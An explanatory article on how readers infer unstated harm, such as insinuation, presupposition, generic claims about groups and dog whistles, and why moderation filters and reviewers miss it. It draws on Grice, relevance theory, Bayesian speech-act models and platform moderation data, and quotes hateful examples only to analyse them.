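# Implicit meaning in content moderation: how readers infer unstated harm and what filters miss

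## What content moderation is, and what it means for harm to be implied

*Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) opens with the example "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women." Most readers take this to mean that women candidates are less qualified, although the writer never states it. The sentence contains no insult and no word that a platform would ban, and the writer could defend it as a remark only about standards.

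Content moderation means deciding which posts an online platform removes, restricts, labels or leaves alone, and enforcing those decisions. Many cases can be decided from the wording alone. Posts like the hiring sentence are harder because readers infer the objectionable part. A text's implied meaning is what readers take it to convey beyond its literal meaning. An implied statement is an implied meaning written out as a plain sentence, such as "women candidates are less qualified".

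Platforms carry far too many posts for people to read them all, so software makes the first judgement on most of them. For *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected 630 million records of individual moderation decisions that eight platforms sent to a European Union database in the second half of 2025. Those records cover only decisions to act, so they exclude posts that platforms checked and left up.

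### How a post moves through moderation

A filter is any automated system that scores or sorts posts for moderation. Many filters are classifiers, which use examples labelled by people to learn which patterns of wording go with a category such as hateful or not hateful. A classifier then gives each new post a score for that category. A large language model (LLM), which developers train on very large amounts of text, can also serve as a filter. It receives the post with written instructions, often the platform's own rule, and generates a verdict that can include reasons.

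The human judgements come from annotators, who label examples for research datasets, and reviewers, who decide actual cases for a platform. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also trains its filters on its reviewers' decisions.

Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system that then deletes the post, demotes it so that fewer people see it, or sends it to a reviewer. The simplest arrangement uses two thresholds for the model's score. The platform removes posts that score above the upper threshold, leaves alone those below the lower one, and queues the rest for a person to review.

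Meta ranks posts in its review queue by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. The last criterion makes implied harm harder to catch, because a filter that fails to detect the harm in a post will also rate the post as unlikely to break a rule. Users can report such a post, but a person may never read it, because Meta's software closes the report automatically if it can analyse the post. Reviewers may receive extra background on difficult cases, and according to Meta's *How review teams work*, they can escalate these cases to specialists in the subject or the policy.

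Users can appeal when a platform removes their posts. In one set of appeals to the Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's decisions, three users had written variations on "we will kill you" in a mocking first-person voice to criticize views they opposed. A classifier for hostile speech flagged the posts, and six of the seven reviewers who saw them judged them to be death threats. Meta removed the posts and restored them only when the Board took up the cases. The Board concluded that nobody could reasonably read any of the three as a threat. Both the classifier and most of the reviewers had missed the harmless meaning implied by the violent words.

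EU users can also challenge a platform's decision through independent bodies that settle disputes out of court. These bodies have reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving large platforms, and eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that they overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. People contest the decisions they think are wrong, so this figure doesn't measure how often platforms err overall.

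Moderation work is shifting quickly from people to software. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in June that Meta planned to hand over more than 90% of review work for certain kinds of content by the end of the year, mostly to LLMs. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* says that people will still write the policies and make the most complex decisions, including the final ones on appeals against disabled accounts. But employees told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up, according to Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026).

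### Explicit and implied harm

Harm is explicit when the words state it literally, and implied when readers have to infer it. *Understanding Abuse* (Waseem, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) made this distinction standard in research on abusive language. It compared the distinction to the one between denotation, a term's literal meaning, and connotation, its social and cultural associations.

Implied harm turns up in every area that moderators deal with:

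- **Hate speech.** A post stating that some ethnic group "belong in a zoo" conveys that its members are animals.
- **Threats.** "You inspire my inner serial killer" means, put bluntly, "I want to kill you".
- **Harassment.** Someone called a beauty pageant contestant's intelligence "breathtaking". It passes for praise until one learns that she had just given a poor answer.
- **Misinformation.** Suppose someone posts: "The vaccine clinic opened on Monday. By Wednesday a local teacher was dead." Both statements may be true, and many readers will still come away believing that the vaccine killed her.

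Some people who write sentences like the one about hiring do not notice what they are implying. Waseem and colleagues count unconscious slights among the implicit forms of abuse.

Researchers often use a cruder test because a computer can apply it. In *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022), an abusive post is explicit if it contains slurs or profanity and implicit if it does not. The two definitions give different answers for a sentence like "I hate" followed by the name of a group. The keyword test classes it as implicit because it has no slur or swear word, but the reader has nothing to infer, and *HateCheck* (2020), a set of 3,728 test posts for hate speech filters, classes it as explicit. The keyword test also depends on a complete list of keywords. In *Implicitly Abusive Language* (2021), Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder read 2,500 abusive posts in which a lexicon had found no abusive word.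 In 14.5% of them, the abuse was explicit but used a word missing from the lexicon. A study that reports how a filter did on "implicit" abuse may be using either definition.

Keywords can also lead a filter to flag harmless posts. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) points to people who reclaim a slur for their own group and people who argue against hate speech. Their posts can contain the same words that a filter looks for.

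### Disguised spelling, coded vocabulary and inferred meaning

People who write about moderation tend to group together different ways in which a harmful meaning may not be apparent from the text. ICCT's *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), an analysis of extremist content by a counter-terrorism research centre, classes misspellings, coded language and irony together as "concealment of meaning". This grouping may help someone looking for suspicious posts, but it is less useful for explaining why a filter failed, since the remedies have little in common.

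Disguised spelling changes the letters of a word. *HateCheck* includes a simple case, "haet" for "hate". Readers recognize the intended word at a glance, and an ordinary word list can detect it once software has restored the usual spelling.

Coded vocabulary keeps a word's usual spelling but gives it a second meaning that only some readers have learned. Waseem and colleagues mention forum users who used the names of technology companies and products in place of ethnic slurs. Readers who know the substitution understand it almost immediately, but a dictionary won't explain it to anyone else. A platform can add the word to its list of flagged terms, but it will then also flag people who are writing about the actual company or product.

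With inferred meaning, as in the hiring sentence, every word keeps its usual spelling and sense. A moderator has no altered spelling to correct and no code word to look up, and a list that banned "standards", "hire" and "women" would be useless.

*Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in finer detail, based on how a reader recovers the hidden meaning. Its 11 classes include altered letters, existing signs with a newly agreed meaning, and roundabout phrasing that readers resolve by inference. Two trained annotators applied the scheme to 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky and agreed well on the class, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 (the measure corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). So people can tell the mechanisms apart in practice, even though a single expression may combine several. The boundaries also move over time, because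 a hint that readers at first had to work out can, with enough repetition, become a code they know.

### Misses, false alarms and how to count them

A filter can fail to flag a harmful post, which is called a miss, or flag a harmless one, which is called a false alarm. The invented counts below describe a filter that has checked 1,000 posts, 40 of them harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
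|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit harm | 28 | 2 | 30 |
| Implied harm | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Harmless | 20 | 940 | 960 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Recall is the share of harmful posts that the filter flagged, here 30 of 40, or 75%. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here is 66.7 on a scale from 0 to 100. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a filter that flagged all 1,000 posts, with perfect recall but 4% precision, would have an F1 of 7.7. The ordinary average would be 52. Accuracy is an even worse guide, because a filter that flagged nothing would be right about 96% of these posts.

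The rows are more informative than the totals because the overall recall of 75% hides the gap between 93% for explicit harm and 20% for implied harm. Explicit posts are more numerous, so they raise the overall figure. Meta's results, which it gave the Guardian in November 2026 and which Dupré quotes, are also averages. They show its newer AI systems making 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and finding 10% more violations. Those averages could improve while recall on implied harm stayed the same or fell.

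Lowering a filter's threshold for flagging posts mostly replaces misses with false alarms, and at Meta's scale an overly aggressive setting removes millions of harmless posts. Outsiders can rarely tell how a platform has balanced the two errors. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy examines a quarter in late 2024 when Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled, to 66.6 million. Successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests that false alarms had increased. But many people never appeal, so nobody outside the company can work out the precision. Recall is even harder to measure, because someone would have to sample the posts the filter didn't flag and judge them one by one. EU law requires platforms to publish indicators of their automated systems' accuracy, but Davy considers what they have published so far essentially meaningless.

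### The text and the reader

In the table, the ten posts with implied harm were already known. In practice, a person has to read posts and decide which ones imply harm. Waseem and colleagues found that annotators have considerably more trouble with implicit abuse than with explicit abuse, partly because the connotations of implicit abuse can depend on specialist knowledge. Recognizing the harm depends partly on what the reader knows about old stereotypes, recent events or the people involved, and a filter that receives only the text does not receive this information.

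*Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, by Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), includes the example comment "Look at how 'brave' she is for wearing that." The comment could be admiration under a photograph of a woman who has put on a banned political badge, but it is probably a jibe about her body under a photograph of a woman in a swimsuit. A filter that always classifies the same text the same way will be wrong about one of the two comments, however well it processes English.

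Better models narrow this gap but don't close it. Wang and colleagues distinguish posts that require background knowledge, such as a historical event that identifies the target, from posts that are missing their own context. An LLM can often supply the background from its training, but it can't take into account the photograph a comment appeared under unless the platform provides it. Human readers face the same limit. Wiegand and colleagues could not assign 23.9% of their 2,500 posts to any type of implied abuse, and a large share of these, some as short as "Ouch!", made no sense as abuse without the missing links and attachments.

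A veiled threat violates Meta's *Violence and incitement* policy only when the post contains a threat signal and there is also a separate contextual signal. According to Meta's *Content Targeting Human Rights Defender in Peru*, the company makes this assessment only for posts that have been escalated.

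## How readers arrive at a meaning that was not written

Readers can infer an unwritten statement from a sentence in several ways, which commit the author to that statement to different degrees. Some inferred statements must be true if the sentence is true. Others are closer to guesses about why someone would write the sentence. Linguists and philosophers have simple tests for telling them apart.

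### Entailment and presupposition

One sentence entails another if the first cannot be true while the second is false. "No woman in this department earned her job" names nobody, but if Priya is a woman in the department, it entails that she did not earn hers. Her colleagues will read it as an insult to her. A reader can test for entailment by asserting the sentence and denying the inference together. "No woman in this department earned her job, but Priya did" is a contradiction, so the author can't maintain the general claim while denying that it applies to Priya.

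A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. "The mayor has stopped taking bribes" takes for granted that the mayor used to take them. The test for a presupposition is whether it remains when the sentence is negated or turned into a question. "The mayor hasn't stopped taking bribes" and "Has the mayor stopped taking bribes?" both keep the accusation. An ordinary entailment doesn't pass this test. "No woman in the department earned her job" entails that Priya, a woman who works there, didn't earn hers, but someone who denies the sentence has said nothing against Priya.

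Often one small word conveys the assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* lists "again", "still", "but" and "even" as examples. "Even the women on the team solved it" implies that the women were the least likely to solve it.

Presuppositions are awkward to challenge. Anyone who answers the sentence about the mayor with "That's not true" seems to be claiming that the bribery continues. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with the question "How old is the current king of France?" To reply well, a person has to notice that France has no king, decide not to answer the question as it stands, and word a correction. In German tests on political topics, three LLMs from 2023 and 2024 often went along with a false presupposition in their own answers. They were generally much better at judging whether an existing answer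 had accepted one, and a filter needs only this second ability.

Political speech is full of both presuppositions and looser inferences. *They want to pretend not to understand* (Paci, Panunzi and Pezzelle, 2025) draws on Italian speeches in which linguists had marked the implicit content they considered manipulative and written out what it conveyed. The dataset has 16,890 presuppositions and 14,932 implicatures. One speaker said that Italy did not need another government led by Mario Monti, and then that the last thing it needed was another government enslaved to the banks. The linguists noted that this implies Monti's government was a slave to the banks. The second "another" presupposes that Italy has already had a government enslaved to the banks, but listeners have to infer that it was Monti's because the speaker put the two sentences side by side.

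### Implicature

That last step is an implicature, a meaning that a reader infers by assuming the author had a reason to say this, in this way. The term comes from the philosopher H. P. Grice, whose *Logic and Conversation* (1975) gives the example of two people discussing a friend who has started work at a bank. One says that the friend is getting on quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. The listener gathers that the speaker thinks the friend is capable of stealing, although the speaker hasn't said so.

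Grice traced inferences about unstated meaning to an expectation that people will say what suits the purpose of the conversation, which he named the Cooperative Principle. Under it he grouped more specific maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more (Quantity), avoid saying what they believe false or lack evidence for (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (Manner). When a remark seems to break a maxim, the listener looks for an unstated belief of the speaker's that would make sense of it. In one of his examples, a teacher writes a reference for a student who wants a philosophy job, and mentions only his excellent English and regular attendance. The teacher knows the student and knows that the employer wants to know more, so the employer infers that he is reluctant to write what he believes, which is that the student is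 no good at philosophy.

To work out an implicature, the listener uses the meaning of the words, the maxims, the context and general background knowledge. The listener also assumes that the speaker has the same information and knows that they share it. This last ingredient is common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that author and reader share and treat as shared. The sentence "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" can be taken through Grice's pattern like this:

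1. The writer has said that an employer should not lower its standards as a means of hiring more women. This does not describe anyone's abilities.
2. People rarely bother to warn against a plan that could not work. With a fixed number of jobs, lower standards would bring in more women only if the present ones keep out women more often than men. If women met them as often as men did, the warning would be pointless.
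3. The warning makes sense if the writer believes that women applicants fall short more often.
4. The stereotype of the less able woman is familiar, so the writer can expect readers to think of it, and has done nothing to stop them.
5. The reader concludes that, in the writer's view, women candidates are less qualified.

The test for an implicature is whether the author can cancel it without contradiction. "We shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" suggests that women are less qualified, but the author can coherently remove that suggestion by adding, "The women who apply already exceed them, and it's the interview panel that turns them down." The situation can also cancel an implicature. If the personnel department had proposed that morning to drop an exam to recruit women, the sentence might only be a reply to that proposal. But "the mayor has stopped taking bribes, though he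 never took any" makes no sense, because "stopped" presupposes that he once took them.

These tests distinguish kinds of inference, and a single sentence may support more than one kind. "We shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" and "We *should* lower our standards to hire more women" give opposite advice but leave much the same impression of women. Part of the inference therefore behaves like a presupposition, because the words "to hire more women" imply in both sentences that lower standards would lead to more women being hired. A further sentence can still cancel that idea.

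Changing the wording does not usually remove the implication. "The bar stays where it is, even if that means fewer female colleagues" conveys the same thing in almost entirely different words. Grice observed that a conversational implicature generally depends on what a person says, not on the particular words used, unless it arises from the manner of expression. He also noted that a statement can be true and its implicature false. A fact-checker who confirms every stated claim may therefore leave the misleading part unchecked.

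The derivation is weakest between steps 3 and 5. A standard of ten years of unbroken employment, for example, might well exclude more women than men without being evidence of who can do the job, and the writer might know that. Grice accepted that several beliefs could explain the same remark, in which case the implicature is as indefinite as the list of explanations. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects, his definition counts a belief as implicated only if the remark makes no cooperative sense without it, and no single belief meets that condition when several could explain the remark.

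Grice's reasoning also predicts inferences that readers don't make. Readers of "Some athletes smoke" infer that not all of them do, supposedly because the author would otherwise have made the stronger statement. "Several athletes smoke" is also stronger, yet hardly anyone infers that it is false. The reasoning can justify an inference that readers already draw, but it does not reliably predict which one they will draw. A programmer therefore could not simply build the maxims into a filter and expect it to identify implied statements.

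### Generic statements about groups

"Immigrants commit crimes" is a generic statement, which means it describes a group without indicating how many of its members fit the description. On the weakest reading, it means that some immigrants commit crimes, which is true of any large group and so gives readers little information. Grice made a similar point about "Women are women", which is uninformative when taken literally, so listeners have to explain why the speaker chose that particular tautology. A reader who wonders why the author singled out immigrants will probably conclude that the author thinks crime is typical of them.

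One law-abiding immigrant is enough to refute "All immigrants commit crimes" but not the generic "Immigrants commit crimes", just as "Mosquitoes carry malaria" is not refuted by the fact that most mosquitoes never do. Generics are therefore useful to anyone who wants to disparage a group. Readers may apply the statement to every immigrant they meet, and when someone produces a counterexample, the author can correctly reply that they never said "all".

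### A different account of what drives the inference

Grice's explanation depends on cooperation, and someone who writes a hostile post is not obviously cooperating with the people it attacks. But people draw implicatures even from speakers they distrust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a defendant who, when the prosecutor asks whether he was in the bank on the day of the robbery, answers "I took my mother to the hospital that day." Everyone in court understands this as a no, including those who suspect he is trying to mislead them.

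*Relevance Theory* (Wilson and Sperber, 2004) bases its account of interpretation on attention instead of the Cooperative Principle. People automatically tend to pick out information that gives them worthwhile conclusions for little mental effort. Anyone who addresses an audience, even a liar or an incompetent communicator, asks for its attention and so encourages it to presume that the message will be worth the effort. The reader then tries interpretations in the order they come to mind and stops at the first one that meets this expectation.

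In one of their examples, Peter asks whether John has repaid some money, and Mary says no, John forgot to go to the bank. Peter expects her answer to explain why. He uses the first assumption that provides an explanation, that people get money from banks, and so also understands that she doesn't mean a river bank. He adjusts the literal and implied meanings together until they fit, and doesn't need to settle the literal one first.

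On this account, a reader of the hiring sentence wonders what the warning is for, immediately finds an answer in the stereotype, and stops there without carefully ruling out alternatives. Many readers never consider that the standards themselves are faulty, because that idea takes more effort to reach. A recruiter who has spent the week arguing about employment gaps might think of it first. The recruiter and the other reader could each be confident in a reading that the other finds strange.

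Wilson and Sperber also grade implicatures by strength. A strong implicature is one that the reader must recover for the remark to make sense. A weak implicature is one of a range of similar conclusions, any of which would make sense of the remark, and the reader is partly responsible for choosing it. The hiring sentence strongly implicates that lower standards would let in more women. It implicates more weakly that the women already on the staff didn't deserve their jobs, though some readers will feel sure of it.

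The two theories differ most clearly on irony. Grice held that an ironic speaker conveys the opposite of the words' literal meaning. In Wilson and Sperber's account, ironic speakers echo a thought they attribute to somebody else and express scorn for it. The mocking "we will kill you" posts from the Oversight Board's cases fit this account better, because the people who wrote them were echoing those they opposed, not conveying "we will not kill you."

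Relevance theory can't be used to calculate in advance which interpretation a reader will reach, because nobody has a unit for mental effort or a way to count worthwhile conclusions. Critics quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy consider its explanations as after-the-fact as Grice's.

### Putting probabilities on a reading

Rational speech act (RSA) models describe some of this inference with arithmetic. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) starts with three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker may use one word to pick out one of them. A listener who takes words literally and hears "blue" gives each blue object a probability of 50%. The speaker chooses a word by anticipating how this listener will interpret it. "Circle" would identify the blue circle with certainty and "blue"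 only half the time, so a speaker who means the blue circle chooses "circle" with probability 2/3 and "blue" with probability 1/3. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" work equally well, so the speaker chooses each with probability 1/2.

A second listener reasons about this speaker. On hearing "blue", and with no earlier reason to expect any of the objects, this listener compares 1/2 with 1/3 and arrives at 60% for the square and 40% for the circle. The speaker could have said "circle" and didn't. The rule behind the calculation is a form of Bayes' rule:

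P(meaning | utterance) ∝ P(utterance | meaning) × P(meaning)

P(meaning), the prior, is the probability the listener gave a meaning before the speaker said anything. P(utterance | meaning) is the probability that a speaker with that meaning in mind would choose these words. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The listener multiplies the two probabilities for each possible meaning, then scales the results so that they add up to 100%.

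The speaker chooses utterance *u* to convey a state of affairs *s* with probability proportional to exp(α × [log P(*s* | *u*) − C(*u*)]). P(*s* | *u*) is the literal listener's probability for *s*, C(*u*) is the cost of the utterance, such as its length, and α sets how consistently the speaker chooses the best option. The shapes example uses α = 1 and equal costs. Scontras and colleagues show that the formula gives higher probability to utterances that are true, informative and economical, which corresponds to Grice's maxims of Quality, Quantity and Manner.

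For the hiring sentence, the two possible "meanings" are that the writer believes women are less able and that the writer does not. In this invented example, when recruitment comes up, a writer with the belief would produce the sentence with probability 0.20 and a writer without it with probability 0.02. A reader who thinks 10% of such writers hold the belief compares 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.020 with 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018. The first product is 53% of the total, so the reader puts the chance that this writer holds the belief at 53%. A reader who starts at 50% compares 0.100 with 0.010 and ends at 91%.

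One reader is nearly undecided and the other nearly certain, though both have seen the same words, agree on who tends to write them, and have made no mistake.

Recent events can change the other term. Suppose a well-known company has just announced lower entry requirements to recruit more women, and everybody is discussing it. All kinds of writers become more likely to write the sentence, with a probability of, say, 0.40 for those who hold the belief and 0.20 for those who don't. The ratio drops from ten to two.

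| Reader's prior | After an ordinary post | After the same post during the news story |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 2% |
| 10% | 53% | 18% |
| 50% | 91% | 67% |

The author's history changes the reader's prior. Someone who has read a dozen of the author's jokes about incompetent women may start at 50% instead of 10%. The audience also matters, because authors choose words with it in mind. On a forum where members routinely mock female colleagues, a writer without the belief would foresee the misunderstanding and choose different words. If that lowers the probability of such a writer using these words from 0.02 to 0.005, the reader who began at 10% ends at 82%. Dog whistles rely on differences in what the audience knows, since they have an innocent meaning for most readers and a second, often hostile one for some.

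Readers also use the surrounding text to work out implicit meaning. Paci and colleagues showed nine linguists passages from the Italian speeches with the implicit meaning written out, and asked whether each passage was enough to understand that meaning. If it wasn't, the linguists saw the preceding sentences one at a time, up to five. Based on the answers, the researchers kept four preceding sentences with every passage in their dataset. They had also chosen parliamentary and rally speeches because the implicit content in these seldom depends on outside events. Social media comments often depend on such events.

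These models also distinguish how much a sentence changes a reader's belief from what the reader ends up believing. Scontras and colleagues count an utterance as conveying something if it raises the reader's probability for it beyond what the literal meaning alone would support. The literal content of the hiring sentence is equally compatible with both kinds of writer, so by this definition it conveys prejudice even to the reader whose estimate that the writer is prejudiced rises from 1% to 9%, and who still thinks the writer is probably innocent. A moderator who asks "does this post convey contempt for women?" and one who asks "does this author probably hold women in contempt?" could therefore correctly give different answers.

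The basic model assumes a speaker who wants to inform. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) treats informing as only one possible aim of a speaker, whose listener may be judging something like a defendant's guilt. If a writer wants to win an argument or provoke a reaction, the probability that they would choose each sentence changes, and so does what a reader should conclude from it. Carelessness also matters, because as α approaches zero, the speaker chooses utterances almost at random and the reader can learn almost nothing from the choice of words.

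### Plausible deniability

Because an author can cancel an implicature in the post itself, the author can also disown it later, after somebody objects, by claiming that the reader should have assumed a different background. This ability to disown an implied meaning because one never stated it is called plausible deniability. "I was only talking about standards" is believable because someone without the prejudice could have written the sentence. "I never said the mayor took bribes" is literally correct but much less convincing, because "stopped taking bribes" has no innocent reading. Experiments on innuendo have found that even denials can leave suspicion behind, so a denial may protect the author without undoing the harm.

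Denying a threat can work even when everybody has understood it. Camp's *Just saying, just kidding* cites a 1926 newspaper report about Detroit bank robbers who picked up a cashier on the street and asked about his family, saying, "Wouldn't it be a pity if anything happened to break it up?" The cashier had no doubt what they meant, but he knew it from the situation and the men in front of him, which is hard to prove to anybody who wasn't there. According to Camp, a person who denies a threat pretends that the words belonged to a different, harmless conversation and invites outsiders to judge them as if they had.

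President Trump told James Comey, then director of the FBI, "I hope you can let this go," referring to an investigation of Michael Flynn. Comey testified that he took this as a direction, because Trump had said it to him alone and because of how he read the president. Senator James Risch kept returning to the words, which expressed a hope and gave no order. Like Risch, a moderator who sees only the text of a post has to go by the words, whatever the people involved understood.

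A listener who objects to an insinuation has to be the first to put it into words, and can expect the speaker to answer, "You said it, not me." But letting it pass allows the insinuation, or the assumptions behind it, to become common ground.

Camp attributes the difficulty largely to a lack of proof, since outsiders can't establish which background assumptions applied. Sam Berstler, a philosopher at MIT, puts more weight on social convention. According to MIT News, her paper *Non-Epistemic Deniability* connects deniability with norms that keep people from acknowledging what they all know. If that is right, better evidence would not always remove a speaker's deniability, because people can have enough evidence of what was meant and still be unwilling to acknowledge it.

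Philosophers disagree about how far insinuation protects a speaker. Camp quotes Elizabeth Fricker, who holds that nobody can pin an insinuation on a speaker, because it depends on private intentions and a lie about those "may be suspected, but cannot be refuted". Camp disagrees, arguing that a denial works only while at least one other interpretation would be reasonable in the circumstances. If every reasonable interpretation includes the objectionable message, the speaker is answerable for it, whatever he claims to have meant.

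### The author's meaning and the reader's inference

This reflects a disagreement about who determines what a sentence implies. The percentages in the table concern what the writer probably believes, which doesn't settle what the writer meant by the sentence.

Most philosophers tie a speaker's meaning to the speaker's intentions. On this view, an author implicates only what they intend to convey, and anything else a reader infers is not part of what the author meant. In an example from Wilson and Sperber, a host notices that a guest's glass is empty and concludes that she might like another drink. She hasn't told him so, but she would have if she had waved the glass at him. Like the glass that just happens to be empty, a thoughtless slight can be good evidence of the author's attitudes without being a message.

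Grice's account covers authors who foresee a hostile reading and post anyway, because it includes a speaker who intends the listener to draw the conclusion "or is at least willing to allow" it. Some phrases also customarily carry an implicature. Someone who innocently tells a wife "Your husband saw a woman last night" will mislead her, because English speakers use "a woman" in such sentences for somebody other than a wife or close relative. The wife bases her inference on common usage, even though the speaker never intended it.

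Jennifer Saul and Mitchell Green have proposed defining implicature by what a speaker could *properly* convey with a remark. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, propriety doesn't single out one reading. "I ate some of the cookies" can properly convey that the speaker left some, that the speaker isn't sure whether any are left, or, as an understatement, that they are all gone.

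Under Camp's standard, speakers are liable for what a reasonable speaker would expect a reasonable hearer to take the words to mean in their context. The standard doesn't depend on private intentions, so it suits moderation, where nobody can inspect an author's mind. The Oversight Board applied much the same test to the mocking posts. The standard works well when reasonable readers agree. But the readers who started with 10% and 50% suspicion both reasoned correctly, so the standard doesn't determine which reading counts until somebody decides how much suspicion a reasonable reader brings to the post.

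## Coded words and phrases understood by only some readers

Camp's standard depends on what a reasonable hearer would take a remark to mean. Dog whistles complicate it, because one reasonable hearer may know a second meaning that another does not. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "we need to end the cosmopolitan experiment." Many people understand "cosmopolitan" as "worldly" and take the sentence as a complaint about well-travelled elites. Others know that antisemites use the word to mean Jews, and take the sentence as an attack on Jews.

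Readers of the hiring sentence reached different conclusions because they started with different suspicions. A dog whistle can lead readers to different conclusions even when they start with the same suspicion. In this invented example, an insider and an outsider see an author they don't know use a certain phrase, and both start out thinking there is a 10% chance that the author is hostile to some group. The insider knows that hostile authors use the phrase in 5% of their posts and other authors in 0.1%. The outsider has never noticed a pattern and assumes that everyone uses it in 0.1% of their posts. Both then apply Bayes' rule.

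| Reader | If the author is hostile | If the author is not | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 | 0.001 × 0.90 = 0.0009 | 85% |
| Outsider | 0.001 × 0.10 = 0.0001 | 0.001 × 0.90 = 0.0009 | 10% |

Rereading the post wouldn't help the outsider, because the missing fact is how other people use the phrase. Learning the insider's figures would be enough to raise a reviewer's estimate from 10% to 85%. Even the insider can't be sure, because about 15 of every 100 authors who look this suspicious are innocent.

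### What the audience notices and what the speaker intends

Saul (2018), in *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language*, classifies dog whistles by whether the speaker intends a second message and whether the people it influences notice it.

An overt dog whistle is a code that its target audience consciously recognizes and everyone else misses. In his 2003 State of the Union speech, President George W. Bush spoke of the "wonder-working power" in the goodness and faith of the American people. Most listeners heard routine patriotic rhetoric, but fundamentalist Christians use that phrase for the power of Christ. They could understand Bush to be talking about Christ, or just notice that he spoke as they did. When Saul presented the example in the United States, some Christians found the reading about Christ exactly right, while others thought it would make the sentence heretical.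 Even insiders may disagree about what a code means, and a coded message need not be hostile.

A covert dog whistle influences people who don't notice it. Saul describes an experiment in which Hurwitz and Peffley asked people whether they would rather spend money on prisons for "violent criminals" or on antipoverty programs. A second group, chosen at random, got the same question about "violent inner city criminals". In the first group, people's racial attitudes were unrelated to their answers. In the second group, people who held negative stereotypes of black Americans and thought the justice system was fair were more likely to choose prisons, and people with the opposite views were less likely to. The words "inner city" led people to answer according to attitudes they already held, even though the question didn't mention race.

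Pointing out a covert dog whistle can weaken it. In 1988 the campaign of George H. W. Bush made an issue of Willie Horton, a black prisoner who had raped a woman and stabbed a man while on leave from prison. An advertisement about him showed his photograph but never mentioned race. Racially resentful voters were more likely to favor Bush the more they saw of it, but this relationship began to fade after Jesse Jackson called the advertisement racist. Other events in the campaign could also explain the change, but experiments by the political scientist Tali Mendelberg support the same explanation. She found that racial resentment affected people's policy preferences after they watched an implicitly racial advertisement but not after an explicitly racial one.

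People can also use a dog whistle unintentionally. The Horton advertisement ran only briefly in a small area, and most of its audience saw it because news programs kept replaying it in reports on crime and negative campaigning. Saul calls such repetitions amplifier dog whistles. They have the same effect as the original, but she does not hold the journalists responsible for the message they spread. A moderator who sees only the text can't tell whether a dog whistle was intentional. Quaranto observes in *Dog Whistles, Covertly Coded Speech, and the Practices that Enable Them* that critics of phrases like "law and order" often infer a racist intention from the words alone.

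Saul disagrees with the philosopher Jason Stanley about whether the harm comes from the word itself. Stanley argues that American news media have paired "welfare" with images of black people so often that the word now conveys that black people are lazy, and that a speaker can't cancel this implication. Saul gives the example of a black speaker who tells a black audience that her mother was on welfare while earning an engineering degree. Nobody there would think she was calling black people lazy. The "inner city" experiment also counts against Stanley's view, because the phrase made some respondents less supportive of prisons.

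If Stanley were right, a platform could reasonably act on the word wherever it appeared. But Saul argues that the effect depends on who is listening and what they already believe. She also argues that a covert dog whistle conveys no particular proposition, so a moderator would have no definite implied statement to compare with a rule.

### A signal of who is speaking

In *How dogwhistles work*, the linguists Henderson and McCready (2018) use the speaker's persona, meaning the social identity that a way of talking signals, to explain why only some hearers recover the hidden message. Mendelsohn and colleagues apply this account to "cosmopolitan". The speaker conveys the ordinary content of the sentence and also signals membership in a certain group. Insiders pick up both, recognize the speaker as an antisemite, and infer that "cosmopolitan" here means "Jewish". Outsiders pick up only the ordinary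 content, and the speaker can later deny having meant anything else.

The 85% in the table is the insider's estimate of who the author is, which is the first step in this process. The second step is using that estimate to decide what the phrase refers to, but some dog whistles don't involve it. McCready (2020), in *Dogwhistles. Ideology and trust*, distinguishes identifying dog whistles, which only signal the persona, from enriching ones, which also add to the message for readers who recognize the persona. "Wonder-working power" is an identifying dog whistle if all it tells fundamentalists is that Bush is one of them.

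In their later book *Signaling without Saying*, Henderson and McCready reject the idea that dog whistles are standard Gricean implicatures. Unlike Grice's listener, an outsider who hears the "cosmopolitan" sentence has no reason to look for an unstated belief, because a complaint about worldly elites makes sense as it stands.

Saul thinks implicature does explain some cases. Conservative politicians, including George W. Bush, have condemned the Dred Scott decision, an 1857 ruling that no black person could be a US citizen. Hardly anyone defends the ruling, so listeners wonder why a candidate would bring it up. Those who know that opponents of abortion often compare it to *Roe v. Wade* can work out why. Both accounts can be right, because condemning Dred Scott sounds odd to people who don't know the code, while "cosmopolitan" doesn't.

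### From closed forum to mainstream feed

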